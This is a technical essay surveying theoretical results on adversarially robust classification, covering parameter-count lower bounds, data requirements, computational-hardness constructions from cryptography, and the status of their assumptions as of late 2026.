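Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and distances are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The score f\* equals 1 on class A and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/γ, so it is at least 1 − ρ within distance r = ργ of A. Within r of class B, it is at most −(1 − ρ). A network whose score is within 1 − ρ of f\* at every input therefore has the correct sign at every point within r of either class.

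Li and colleagues obtain such a network with a standard technique from approximation theory. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cubes with sides of about (1 − ρ)γ. Within one cube, f\* changes by at most about 1 − ρ, so it is enough to store one value per cube and interpolate between them, which a ReLU network can do by adding up bumps. The number of cubes is

( 1 / ((1 − ρ)γ) )^d,

and the number of parameters is the same up to much smaller factors.

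For γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the cubes have sides of 0.05. That makes 400 cubes in two dimensions, about 10 trillion in ten dimensions, and about 10^1020 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

This method may be wasteful, so the number of cubes doesn't show how many parameters are necessary. But if we know only that the classes are separated, an exponential number can be necessary even without robustness. If we place a point at every position of a grid with spacing 2γ, the classes are at least 2γ apart however we label the points. An architecture that can handle all separated classes must therefore be able to produce every labelling of the grid. Ordinary networks of manageable size classify photographs accurately, so this example, which is hard even without robustness, doesn't explain why robustness is difficult. Li and colleagues therefore looked for data that are easy to classify accurately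 but hard to classify robustly.

### Two million coin tosses and a plane

Let d = 10 and γ = 0.1. The first nine coordinates each take one of five values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1), which gives a grid of 5⁹ = 1,953,125 positions. Each position holds one point, and a coin toss determines whether it belongs to class A, with its tenth coordinate slightly above 1/2, or class B, with its tenth coordinate slightly below 1/2. Points of different classes occupy different grid positions, so they are at least 2γ = 0.2 apart.

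The plane on which the tenth coordinate equals 1/2 separates the classes perfectly, and describing a plane takes only 11 parameters. Li and colleagues show that if a plane can separate two classes, an algorithm finds a plane with a test error of at most β in polynomial time, using a number of examples proportional to d/β². With d = 10 and β = 5%, d/β² is 4,000. The algorithm uses convex optimisation to find a plane that fits the n training examples. Because planes are such a limited family, the test error exceeds the training error by at most about √(d/n).

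A robust classifier cannot rely on the tenth coordinate. We can place the points as close to the plane as we like, so we place them closer than r. An attacker can then move every point onto the plane, where the tenth coordinate gives no information about the class. The classifier must therefore determine the label from the other nine coordinates, which requires it to store the result of every coin toss.

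If an architecture can do this for all possible results, it can label the 5⁹ points on the plane in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least 5⁹. In general it is about (1/(2γ))^(d−1). The number of parameters this requires depends on what we assume about the network:

- With 32-bit parameters, an architecture can compute at most 2^(32p) functions, so p must be at least 5⁹/32, or about 61,000.
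- With parameters of unlimited precision, the VC dimension can be as high as about p², which gives only about 1,400.
- The theorem of Li and colleagues covers all ReLU networks with p parameters at once, however they are wired. They fit all of these networks into a single one with about p³ parameters, whose VC dimension is at most about p⁶. The resulting bound is (1/(2γ))^((d−1)/6), or about 11.

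For d = 10, the published bound does not exceed the size of the plane. It becomes large only in higher dimensions, reaching about 10^91 for d = 784 with the same γ.

If all the points are equally likely, Li and colleagues prove the exponential bound even for networks that misclassify a tenth of them under attack. By the counting argument for 32-bit parameters, such a network still needs about 32,000 parameters in the ten-dimensional example. A smaller robustness radius r doesn't lower the bound, because we can move the points closer to the plane. Robust memorization, by contrast, takes far fewer parameters when ρ is small.

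Li and colleagues describe their result as an exponential separation between robust training error and robust test error, since about nd parameters are enough to make the robust training error low. In the example, protecting 4,000 training points takes about 40,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, and protecting the whole grid the same way takes about 20 million. The test data are hard only because the network must memorise exponentially many independent labels.

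The theorem extends to any model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with p, and it fails without this condition. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) constructs a network with five layers and a width of d (or 4, if d is smaller) that can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Its size stays the same however small the error, so it could approximate f\*. The network relies on unusual activation functions, including one that rounds down to a whole number, and on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets it store a long list of values as the remainders of one enormous integer. For a grid of just 25 cells, the paper's bound on the size of the weights has more than 600 digits. The one-parameter network described earlier uses the same loophole.

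### A clue that the attacker can erase

The idea behind the plane goes back to a similar example that Nakkiran built in 2019. Let z be a random string of bits and g a function that assigns each string a label, 0 or 1. The input consists of z and one extra coordinate, equal to a small number times g(z). An ordinary classifier can read the label off the extra coordinate. But a small change to the input can erase that information, and the classifier then has to compute g from z. If g is a random function, doing this much better than guessing takes time exponential in the length of z.

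Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests a milder version in which g is hard only for networks up to a certain size. In that case a robust classifier exists, but it must be larger than the networks in use.

In another of Nakkiran's examples, robustness requires only a slightly more complex classifier. Each of d coordinates equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 51%, and its opposite otherwise. With d = 90,000, the sum of the coordinates averages 1,800 for the positive class, with a standard deviation of about 300, so its sign is almost never wrong. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can shift the sum by 45,000. Random noise of the same size shifts it by only about 87, because the changes mostly cancel out. This fits the common observation that networks tolerate random noise much better than attacks.

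Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a robust test error above a positive constant, which is 11% for this radius. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up undoes the attack completely, and takes only a few extra neurons per coordinate.

Linear classifiers here also face a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Summing more coordinates makes the classifier more accurate but lets the attacker change the sum by more. Nakkiran points out that researchers could mistake this tradeoff for a property of the data, when it comes from the restriction to linear classifiers.

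### Are image labels like coin tosses?

Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust test accuracy because they lack expressive power, not because current training algorithms are limited. Their theorem supports this only if photographs resemble the grid. It is also a worst-case result, since it shows only that some labellings of the grid are hard.

Many other labelings need only a small network. Suppose the labels on the 5⁹ positions follow a chessboard pattern, so that any two neighbours have different labels. A robust classifier can round each of the nine coordinates to the nearest grid value, add up the positions, and check whether the total is odd or even. A ReLU network can do this with about 330 nonzero parameters for any ρ below 1. The decision boundary separates each of the two million cells from all its neighbours, but a short rule describes it. *How benign is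 benign overfitting?* (2020) makes the same general point, that a complex decision boundary does not imply a large VC dimension.

High accuracy on new images doesn't show whether the labels of photographs are closer to coin tosses or to the chessboard, because the plane is also accurate on new points. Which they are closer to depends on whether a manageable rule remains after an attacker erases the fragile clues. People classify photographs robustly with brains of finite size, so the rule for photographs cannot need anything like 10^91 parameters, although it might need more than current networks have.

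It would be very difficult to prove that a natural rule requires a huge network. Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021), in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, show that some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot be approximated by any network of polynomial size with weights of reasonable precision, because there are more such functions than networks. This counting argument doesn't identify a particular function. They show that proving the same limit for a function that an algorithm can compute in exponential time, which is a very generous condition, would settle a problem in circuit complexity that had long been open in 2021. The exponential lower bounds for robust classification avoid this obstacle because they also count arbitrary labellings instead of analysing a particular one.

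### Data with fewer dimensions

Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. If they lie on a smooth surface of k dimensions, k might replace d in the exponent. Li and colleagues cite work that compressed MNIST digits to about 10 numbers each. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* estimates an effective dimension of about 28 for CIFAR-10, based on how slowly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the dataset grows.

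For certain well-behaved surfaces, Li and colleagues prove that a robust network exists with about

( √d / ((1 − ρ)γ) )^(C·k·log d)

parameters, where C is a constant. They summarise this as exponential in k, but the factors involving d are not negligible. With k = 10, d = 784, γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and C = 1, the formula gives about 10^183. That is far below 10^1020 and still useless as a guide to building a network.

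The guarantee also covers only altered inputs that stay on the surface. Adding faint noise to a photograph usually moves it off the surface, so the theorem does not cover ordinary attacks.

The lower bound for such data is about

( √(k/d) / (2γ) )^(k/2).

The theorem's lower bound on network size grows exponentially with k if the classes are close together, but it exceeds 1 only when 2γ is less than √(k/d). For k = 10 and d = 784, √(k/d) is 0.11, while the gap between classes that Yang and colleagues measured on MNIST is 0.737. The theorem therefore places no restriction on a dataset like MNIST. It also doesn't show how much larger a network must be to be robust than to be accurate, because the classes it uses may have no simple accurate classifier, even a non-robust one.

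### Steep targets and smooth models

The grid construction needs more cubes when γ is small, which is when f\* is steep. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which requires fewer parameters when the Lipschitz constant is larger, because the law concerns the Lipschitz constant of the fitted model rather than that of f\*.

| | Approximating a target | Fitting noisy labels smoothly |
|---|---|---|
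| L belongs to | the target function | the model |
| Number of parameters | about (L/error)^d | about nd/L² |
| Effect of doubling L | multiplies it by 2^d | divides it by 4 |

In the first case, the network must reproduce a given function everywhere. A steeper function can go up and down more often, so there is more to reproduce. Vardi and colleagues stress that the network itself can be arbitrarily steep. In the second case, the model must match n labels, some of which are noise, but can take any values between the training points. This is easier for a steeper model because its output can change more over a short distance.

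A network can also satisfy both conditions at once. Let x₁, x₂, … be the grid points and f a target with Lipschitz constant L. The function

h(x) = the smallest value of f(xᵢ) + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ over all grid points

agrees with f at every grid point and never has a Lipschitz constant above L. A ReLU network can compute it exactly in ℓ∞ distance, with about d parameters per grid point. Requiring the network to be as smooth as its target therefore costs little compared with the size of the grid.

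In practice, people usually train smooth networks by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, which restricts the functions the networks can represent. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes that ReLU networks built this way can have difficulty representing even the absolute value function. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that other designs avoid this problem. Its residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and can approximate any real-valued function that satisfies the same bound.

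### More parameters or more data?

In the coin-toss example, a large enough network would still be useless without the data to train it. The label at one grid position gives no information about the label at another, so after 4,000 examples a learner would have to guess at 99.8% of the positions. We therefore can't tell from this example whether size or data is the obstacle. To separate the two, we need a task in which a small robust classifier exists and the only difficulty is identifying it.

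In one instance of Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian example, the two classes have centres θ and −θ, where each of the 10,000 coordinates of θ is +1 or −1, and every input has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each coordinate. The sign of θ·x is a robust classifier with 10,000 parameters, but the learner does not know θ.

A learner that has seen one positive example x can use x itself as the weights. New positive inputs then have an average score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is 4.1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 10,200, which fools the classifier about half the time. Averaging 25 examples reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each weight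 to 1 and the average absolute weight to 1.17, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 2,900.

The earlier requirement of about √d examples applies to a fixed attack radius. For a radius r, the requirement grows as r²√d, up to a logarithmic factor, when the noise has a standard deviation of about d^(1/4). When data are scarce, the attacker can shift both classes by the learner's best estimate of their centres, making the two look alike.

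A better choice of model can reduce the need for data. If each coordinate is +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's second example, but the direction θ is unknown, linear classifiers again need about √d examples to be robust. Rounding the inputs first reduces this to one. MNIST images are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues did the same by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. The original network could have learned this layer, so the change made the network less expressive. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

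The amount of data needed can also be exponential. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert) proves this with an example much like the plane. The first d − 1 coordinates are random signs, an arbitrary table determines the label from them, and the last coordinate contains a faint copy of the label. In 23 dimensions, there are about 4.2 million combinations of signs, so a training set of 50,000 examples misses at least 98.8% of them. Averaged over all possible tables, the robust accuracy of any learner is then below 51%.

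Copying the label of the nearest training example gives a matching upper bound. If the classes are 2γ apart in ℓ∞ distance, this rule reaches 99% robust accuracy at ρ = 1/2 with 37·(1/γ)^d examples, because a new input then almost always has a training example within γ, while every example of another class is at least 2γ away. For γ = 0.1 and d = 10, this takes 370 billion examples. The rule stores all of them, so its number of parameters grows with the amount of data.

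### What limits networks on CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert then looked for the same pattern in real images. They split CIFAR-10 into its principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The 2,560 components after the first 512 contain 2% of the variance. The images vary so little along these components that a robust classifier can make little use of them. A network trained on them alone had a certified accuracy of 9%, no better than guessing, while an ordinary network trained on the same components reached 85% accuracy.

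The first 16 components contain 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them reached only 43% accuracy on test images, despite fitting at least 99% of the training images. When the training data contained both sets of components but not the ones in between, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy was 35%. So CIFAR-10 contains faint features that work well for ordinary classification, alongside large features that generalise poorly. Unlike in the theorem, the large features are not useless, and using all the components gave a certified accuracy of 62%.

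Doubling the number of training images added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Smaller datasets got proportionally more passes, so every run used the same computation. Increasing computation without adding images helped much less. Convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well after long training.

Prach and Lampert also trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 until they fitted the CIFAR-10 training set robustly. The fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but add that their networks may still be too small to fit the whole distribution of images robustly.

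That reservation is important because Li and colleagues proved that a network can be large enough to be robust on its training set but far too small to be robust on new images. The data-doubling experiment is better evidence. Test performance improved while the architecture stayed the same, so the architecture must have been able to represent a more robust classifier than the one it learned from fewer images. At those dataset sizes, a lack of data limited the network more than a lack of parameters did.

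This changes with more data. Prach and Lampert trained networks of fixed size on up to a million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, and the gains from adding images eventually diminished. The lower quality of artificial images may have contributed, but they also expect larger models to help once there is much more data. The best Lipschitz network they cite, by another group, reached 78.1% with a million generated images and a carefully designed training setup.

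Collecting enough examples to give every new image a close neighbour is infeasible. Prach and Lampert estimate that, with an effective dimension of 28, it would take at least 10^31 images to bring the typical nearest neighbour within a Euclidean distance of about 1. A robust classifier for photographs therefore has to find patterns that hold well beyond the neighbourhood of its training images.

### From the law of robustness to robust test error

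The law of robustness concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, not robust test error. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the law and robust test error as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) establishes part of this connection for squared error.

Suppose a model fits below the noise level by a margin ε. An attack within distance r can change its output by at most Lr, so the average squared error on the attacked training examples is at most

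( √(σ² − ε) + L·r )².

On new data, the error is at least σ² with or without an attack. A smooth model that fits the noise therefore looks more robust on its training set than it really is, and the difference is at least

σ² − ( √(σ² − ε) + L·r )².

If the labels are coin flips and the model fits them perfectly, L = 2 and r = 0.1 give a difference of at least 0.96. If 2% of otherwise clear labels are flipped, σ² is about 0.08 and the lower bound drops to about 0.04.

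This gap comes from ordinary overfitting. At r = 0 the formula gives ε, the amount by which the model beats the noise level, and the guaranteed gap gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. It does not show that robust generalisation is harder than ordinary generalisation, and it doesn't apply when the labels have no noise, as in the coin-toss example with the plane. (There, each input determines its label exactly.)

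More and colleagues also use the gap to derive lower bounds on L. A standard inequality, set out in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), bounds the difference between test and training error by the Rademacher complexity of the family of losses. For the family of all functions with Lipschitz constant L, this implies that L must be at least about n^(1/d), the same bound that Wu and colleagues found. For functions whose worst-case loss on new data is small, More and colleagues obtain a different bound, which depends on r.

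They interpret the second formula as a sign that the attack radius matters when we consider only models that training might plausibly reach. But the bound of Wu and colleagues already covers those models, and the second formula never exceeds that bound, up to constants. The second formula also gives no useful bound in high dimensions for realistic amounts of data, because it requires n^(−1/d) to be well below ε. Even if the unknown constant in the formula were 1, 100-dimensional data would need more than 2^100 examples, or about 10^30.

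None of these bounds includes the number of parameters p. More and colleagues note that p would enter only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. They also prove that the highest and lowest scores an attacker can reach within distance r of x are functions of x with Lipschitz constant at most L. The counting argument behind the law might therefore work for attacked scores too, but they do not carry this out. They leave cross-entropy and experiments to future work. It remains unproved that a model with about nd/L² parameters will have a low robust test error, or that a much smaller one must have a high robust test error when the labels are clean.

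## Can a robust classifier exist and still be infeasible to find?

A learning task is computationally hard if a good classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm can find it. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of dimensions d. In several of the tasks below, the robust classifier is small, and the only difficulty is finding its parameters.

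Nobody can yet prove that the standard problems computer scientists believe are hard actually are. Researchers therefore either prove limits on a restricted type of algorithm or assume that some well-studied problem is hard. The paper in which Bubeck and colleagues listed the four explanations does the former.

### Directions hidden in Gaussian noise

The restricted type is the statistical query algorithm, which has no access to individual examples. It repeatedly chooses a function h with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of h over each class, with an error of up to τ. Bubeck and colleagues note that most known learning methods fit this description, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent.

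In this task, both classes look like Gaussian noise except along k hidden directions. In a simplified version, an input from class A has coordinate −1 or +1 along each hidden direction, with equal probability. An input from class B has coordinate 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. In both classes, the coordinate averages 0, its square averages 1 and its cube averages 0, as for Gaussian noise. Means and correlations therefore can't be used to find the hidden directions. The classes first differ in the average fourth power of the coordinate, which is 1 in class A and 3 in class B.

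The actual construction uses longer lists of values, whose first m moments match those of Gaussian noise, and blurs them slightly. The values for the two classes are still at least about 1/√m apart.

Anyone who knows the k hidden directions can classify robustly by checking whether most of the input's coordinates along them are close to A's values or to B's. In the simplified version, the classes differ by at least 0.73 along each hidden direction, so with k = 100 they are at least 7.3 apart. In the theorem, the robustness radius can be any constant, while a typical input has length about √d.

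The hidden directions come from an exponentially long list of subspaces that are nearly perpendicular to each other. The logarithm of the list's length is at most of order d, so about d examples are enough to identify the right subspace if we have enough computing time to check every subspace on the list.

A statistical query algorithm can't do this check efficiently. The average of h over a class differs noticeably from its average over pure Gaussian noise only if h is correlated with the pattern in the hidden subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, so their patterns are almost uncorrelated, and any h is correlated with only a tiny fraction of them. For the other subspaces, the Gaussian average is an acceptable answer. Each query therefore rules out very few candidates, and the algorithm needs 2^(d^c) queries for some constant c > 0. This holds even if τ is exponentially small,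 a precision that no feasible dataset could provide.

So far the task is hard even without an attacker. To make ordinary classification easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that equals 0 for class A and a small number ρ for class B. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to separate the classes, but an attacker who can move inputs by more than ρ can erase the difference, as with the plane in the coin-toss example.

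This theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only statistical query algorithms, which leaves out the nearest-neighbour rule, for example. Bubeck and colleagues expect that rule to fail too, because the distances from a new input to the examples of the two classes have almost the same distribution. In 2018, the only problems known to have a fast algorithm despite an exponential bound of this kind involved linear equations over finite fields, and this task does not involve such equations.

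### Random strings and imitations

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) instead used a cryptographic assumption that applies to every efficient algorithm. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. Suppose class A consists of random 1,000-bit strings, and class B consists of the generator's 1,000-bit outputs from random 500-bit seeds. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient classifier can separate the two classes noticeably better than by guessing.

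A robust classifier still exists, because at most 2^500 of the 2^1000 strings are outputs. This classifier assigns a string to class B if flipping at most 50 bits can turn it into an output, and otherwise to class A. An attacker who flips up to 50 bits of an output can't change its label. A random string is vulnerable only if it is within 100 flips of some output, which has a chance of less than one in two billion. But no efficient algorithm can run this classifier, even with a complete description of it. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues point out that the list of four explanations left out the case where a robust classifier exists but can't be run efficiently.

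The construction uses a generator with a trapdoor, secret information that makes its outputs recognisable, so that the classifier is feasible to compute but infeasible to find. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, the product of two large primes, and outputs whether each root is odd or even. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the outputs. Doing so efficiently without the primes would violate the quadratic residuosity assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares.

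The paper describes the resulting classifier as both efficient and robust to changes about as large as the inputs. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan corrected this claim in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019). The trapdoor recognises only exact outputs, so the classifier has to undo an attacker's changes by trying every possibility. There are about 170 million ways to flip three bits in a 1,000-bit string, but about 10^85 ways to flip 50. The known classifier is therefore efficient only against a constant number of flips, and whether a better one exists is an open question in number theory.

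### A secret key and an error-correcting code

Degwekar and colleagues solve this problem with two standard tools. A pseudorandom function F turns a string x into a single bit that depends on a secret key. The bits look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so the recipient can recover it after someone alters part of it.

Take x = 101, and suppose F(x) = 1. In class A, the message is x followed by F(x), or 1011. In class B it is x followed by the opposite bit, or 1010. As a simple code, repeat each bit five times, and then put a class label in front:

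- Class A: 0 11111 00000 11111 11111
- Class B: 1 11111 00000 11111 00000

An ordinary classifier only has to read the first bit, which an attacker can overwrite. A robust classifier with the key ignores the first bit, takes the majority in each block to recover the message, computes F(101), and compares it with the last bit of the message. Three flips in one block would defeat this code, but better codes can still recover the message after an attacker flips an eighth of all the bits.

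The learner does not have the key. Suppose x and the key each have 128 bits. Each example reveals F at one string, which rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 150 examples, the right key is almost certainly the only one left. Finding it by trial could take 2^128 attempts, about 3 × 10^38. If F is pseudorandom, no efficient method can predict it on new strings noticeably better than guessing, so every efficient learner has a robust accuracy of about 50%.

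The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is the minimal assumption in cryptography, and any one-way function is enough to construct pseudorandom functions.

Replacing F with a truly random function gives a different theorem. A robust classifier still exists, but no efficient one does, because almost all functions are too complicated for any program or network of manageable size to compute. This version needs no cryptographic assumption. It is essentially a size bound like Nakkiran's, with an error-correcting code added so that the attacker can't damage the rest of the input.

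### Learning the data perfectly without becoming robust

In a third construction, class A consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and class B consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A linear code is the set of strings that pass a list of parity checks, each requiring an even number of ones among certain bits. A learner can work out the checks from examples by linear algebra, and then classify unaltered inputs and even generate new examples, but it still can't classify robustly. A typical check on a 10,000-bit string involves about 5,000 bits, so ten random flips make its result close to a coin toss.

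The trapdoor is a set of checks that each involve few bits. Suppose there are 10,000 checks, each involving 101 bits, and each bit appears in 101 checks. An attacker who flips ten bits can then affect at most 1,010 checks. The other checks, almost 90%, still give an even count for class A and an odd count for class B, so a majority vote gives the right answer. With unlimited computation, a classifier could withstand about 1,000 flips.

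This construction assumes that either learning parity with noise or a related problem, learning with errors, is hard. Learning with errors uses numbers modulo a large prime. These assumptions are stronger and more specific than the existence of one-way functions, but Degwekar and colleagues consider the task more natural, a judgment they admit is subjective.

### Making adversarial examples hard to find

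Computational hardness can also hinder the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), Garg, Jha and colleagues attach a digital signature to each input, a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Their classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures and passes the rest to an ordinary, fragile classifier.

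To fool the classifier, an attacker must alter the input x and supply a valid signature for the altered version. The signature is short, so replacing it takes little of the allowed change, but finding a valid one means forging it. Adversarial examples therefore exist, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every signature, but no efficient attacker can. The public key comes with the input, and an error-correcting code prevents the attacker from replacing the key within the allowed change.

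A classifier can't always reject suspicious inputs, since a driverless car, for example, has to respond to a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues construct another task, with two labels and no rejection, in which computationally efficient attackers almost never succeed, while attackers with unlimited computation reduce the classifier to guessing. They also prove a converse: under a mild condition on the data, any such gap between limited and unlimited attackers implies that some problems in NP are hard on average, not only in the worst case.

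They acknowledge that their task might seem ad hoc. Ordinary photographs of traffic signs have no signatures, and the attacks on image classifiers described earlier take little computation.

### Straight-line classifiers with imperfect data

The tasks so far were built to be hard. A half-space, which outputs the sign of w·x for a weight vector w, is a more natural classifier. If some half-space classifies all the data correctly with robustness radius r, an efficient algorithm can find one. An attacker can lower an example's score by at most r times a suitable norm of w, so robustness imposes one convex constraint per example.

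Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, study the case where no half-space classifies every example correctly. Matching the best possible robust error exactly is intractable in this case, so they require robustness only at a slightly smaller radius, such as 0.9r, and accept an error about 10% above the best at radius r. If the inputs have size at most 1, their algorithm takes time of about 2^(C/r²) times a power of d under Euclidean attacks, and about d^(C/r²) under ℓ∞ attacks, where C is a constant.

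The algorithm starts from an online learner, which adjusts w whenever it gets an example wrong. If a robust half-space fits all the examples, this learner makes at most about 1/r² mistakes in the Euclidean case. With imperfect data, some examples would mislead it. The algorithm gives it a random misclassified example each time, which works if every example drawn is good, meaning it doesn't mislead the learner. While the error is more than 10% above the best, at least one in eleven misclassified examples is good. The chance of drawing only good examples falls exponentially with 1/r², so the algorithm repeats the process exponentially many times and keeps the best result.

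These running times looked nearly optimal for proper learners, which must output a half-space. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), by the same three researchers, gave the lower bound for Euclidean attacks, and the 2020 paper gave one for ℓ∞ attacks. The researchers concluded that ℓ∞ attacks are provably harder to handle. Both lower bounds assume forms of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproven.

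Diakonikolas and colleagues also cite a hardness result for a slightly richer class, the signs of quadratic polynomials. Proper robust learning is hard for this class even when it contains a perfectly robust classifier, assuming that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms.

### Learning with a richer class

Requiring a learner to be proper, meaning that it must output a classifier from the family being learned, can make robust learning impossible even with unlimited computation. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, using a family whose VC dimension is only 1.

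A finite version of their idea has 300 points, far apart and all labelled +1. Every classifier in the family labels all 300 correctly, but each has its own set of 100 fragile points, where it outputs −1 somewhere within the attack radius. The data come from 200 of the 300 points, and exactly one classifier is robust at all 200. After 100 random examples, a learner has seen about 79 different points. It can choose a classifier that is robust at those, but it has to guess which of the other 221 points never occur. On average, about 55 of the chosen classifier's 100 fragile points will be among the 200 that occur, so its robust error will be about 27%.

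An improper learner, which may choose a classifier outside the family, can output +1 everywhere and make no errors. Combining such constructions of every size produces an infinite family that no proper learner can learn robustly from any fixed number of training examples. Montasser and colleagues also prove that an improper learner always succeeds if the VC dimension is finite, though it may need a number of training examples exponential in that dimension.

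The earlier result of Bubeck and colleagues guarantees that a proper learner choosing from a finite list of N candidates succeeds with about log N examples. The list here has about 2^271 members, so it is no surprise that 100 examples are too few.

### Which assumptions still stand

The table gives the assumption behind each result and its status in December 2026.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
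|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions, statistical query algorithms only | None | Stands |
| Trapdoor generator | Quadratic residuosity | No public refutation |
| Secret key and code | One-way functions exist | Unrefuted |
| Random function and code | None | Stands |
| Noisy codewords | Learning parity with noise, or learning with errors | Unrefuted |
| Signed inputs | One-way functions that are very hard to invert | Unrefuted |
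| Half-spaces, Euclidean lower bound | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Support lost |
| Half-spaces, ℓ∞ lower bound | Gap version of the same hypothesis | Support lost |
| Quadratic classifiers | No efficient randomised algorithms for NP-hard problems | Unrefuted |
| Failure of proper learning | None | Stands |

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to v variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cv) time for some constant c > 0. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the OpenAI algorithm that refuted the hypothesis in October. The exponent in its running time is of order v·log log v/√(log v), which grows more slowly than v. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives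 another refutation.

The gap version states that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable lists of conditions from lists where every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the conditions. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT could also make this distinction, so it would refute the gap version too.

The lower bounds for half-spaces may still be true, because a false hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. OpenAI's new algorithm doesn't directly give a faster way to learn half-spaces. It is also consistent with the weaker hypothesis that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(v^0.99) time, and that hypothesis may be enough to prove a slightly weaker Euclidean bound. The algorithm has no practical effect on training either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions.

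The cryptographic constructions require only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the new algorithm is far from polynomial. Writing the search for a 128-bit key as a 3-SAT problem adds so many variables that the algorithm is no faster than trying every key.

The signed inputs are a slightly more delicate case, because Garg and colleagues keep the signatures short by assuming one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. The new algorithm rules out such functions if they can be computed in linear time. Functions that take longer to compute may still be that hard to invert, and the signatures would also stay short under a weaker assumption, such as that inversion takes time 2^√s for inputs of s bits.

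A proof that P = NP would be far more damaging, since it would rule out all one-way functions. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026) lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

Anthropic recently found a quantum attack on some versions of learning with errors that have extra algebraic structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better attack, quantum or classical, on the unstructured version. Degwekar and colleagues use random matrices without such structure, so their result is unaffected.

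On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to The Rupture Brief's report on the announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws...* (2026), they did not name any algorithm. They said the newer post-quantum standards are safe because those rely on different mathematics, so the weaknesses may concern older systems based on number theory. If the weaknesses include a fast way to factor large numbers, the quadratic residuosity assumption is false and the task with the trapdoor generator is easy to learn. The other constructions don't depend on factoring.

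### What more parameters, data or computation can fix

Four of the examples so far isolate different obstacles to robustness.

| Task | Small robust classifier? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Three points in the plane, straight-line classifier | Yes, but not a straight line | Parameters |
| Two Gaussian clouds with unknown centres | Yes | Data |
| Pseudorandom function with an unknown key | Yes | Computation |
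| Random table of labels | No | Parameters and data |

More parameters don't help with the pseudorandom function, because the theorem covers every polynomial-time learner, whatever size of network it trains. More data doesn't help either, since 150 examples already determine the key and a million more give only the function's values at other strings.

A larger model can still make learning easier in other cases. The lower bounds for half-spaces applied only to learners that output a half-space, and the 2019 paper left the complexity for other learners open. Gao and colleagues' proof that adversarial training succeeds on the training set applies to very wide networks.

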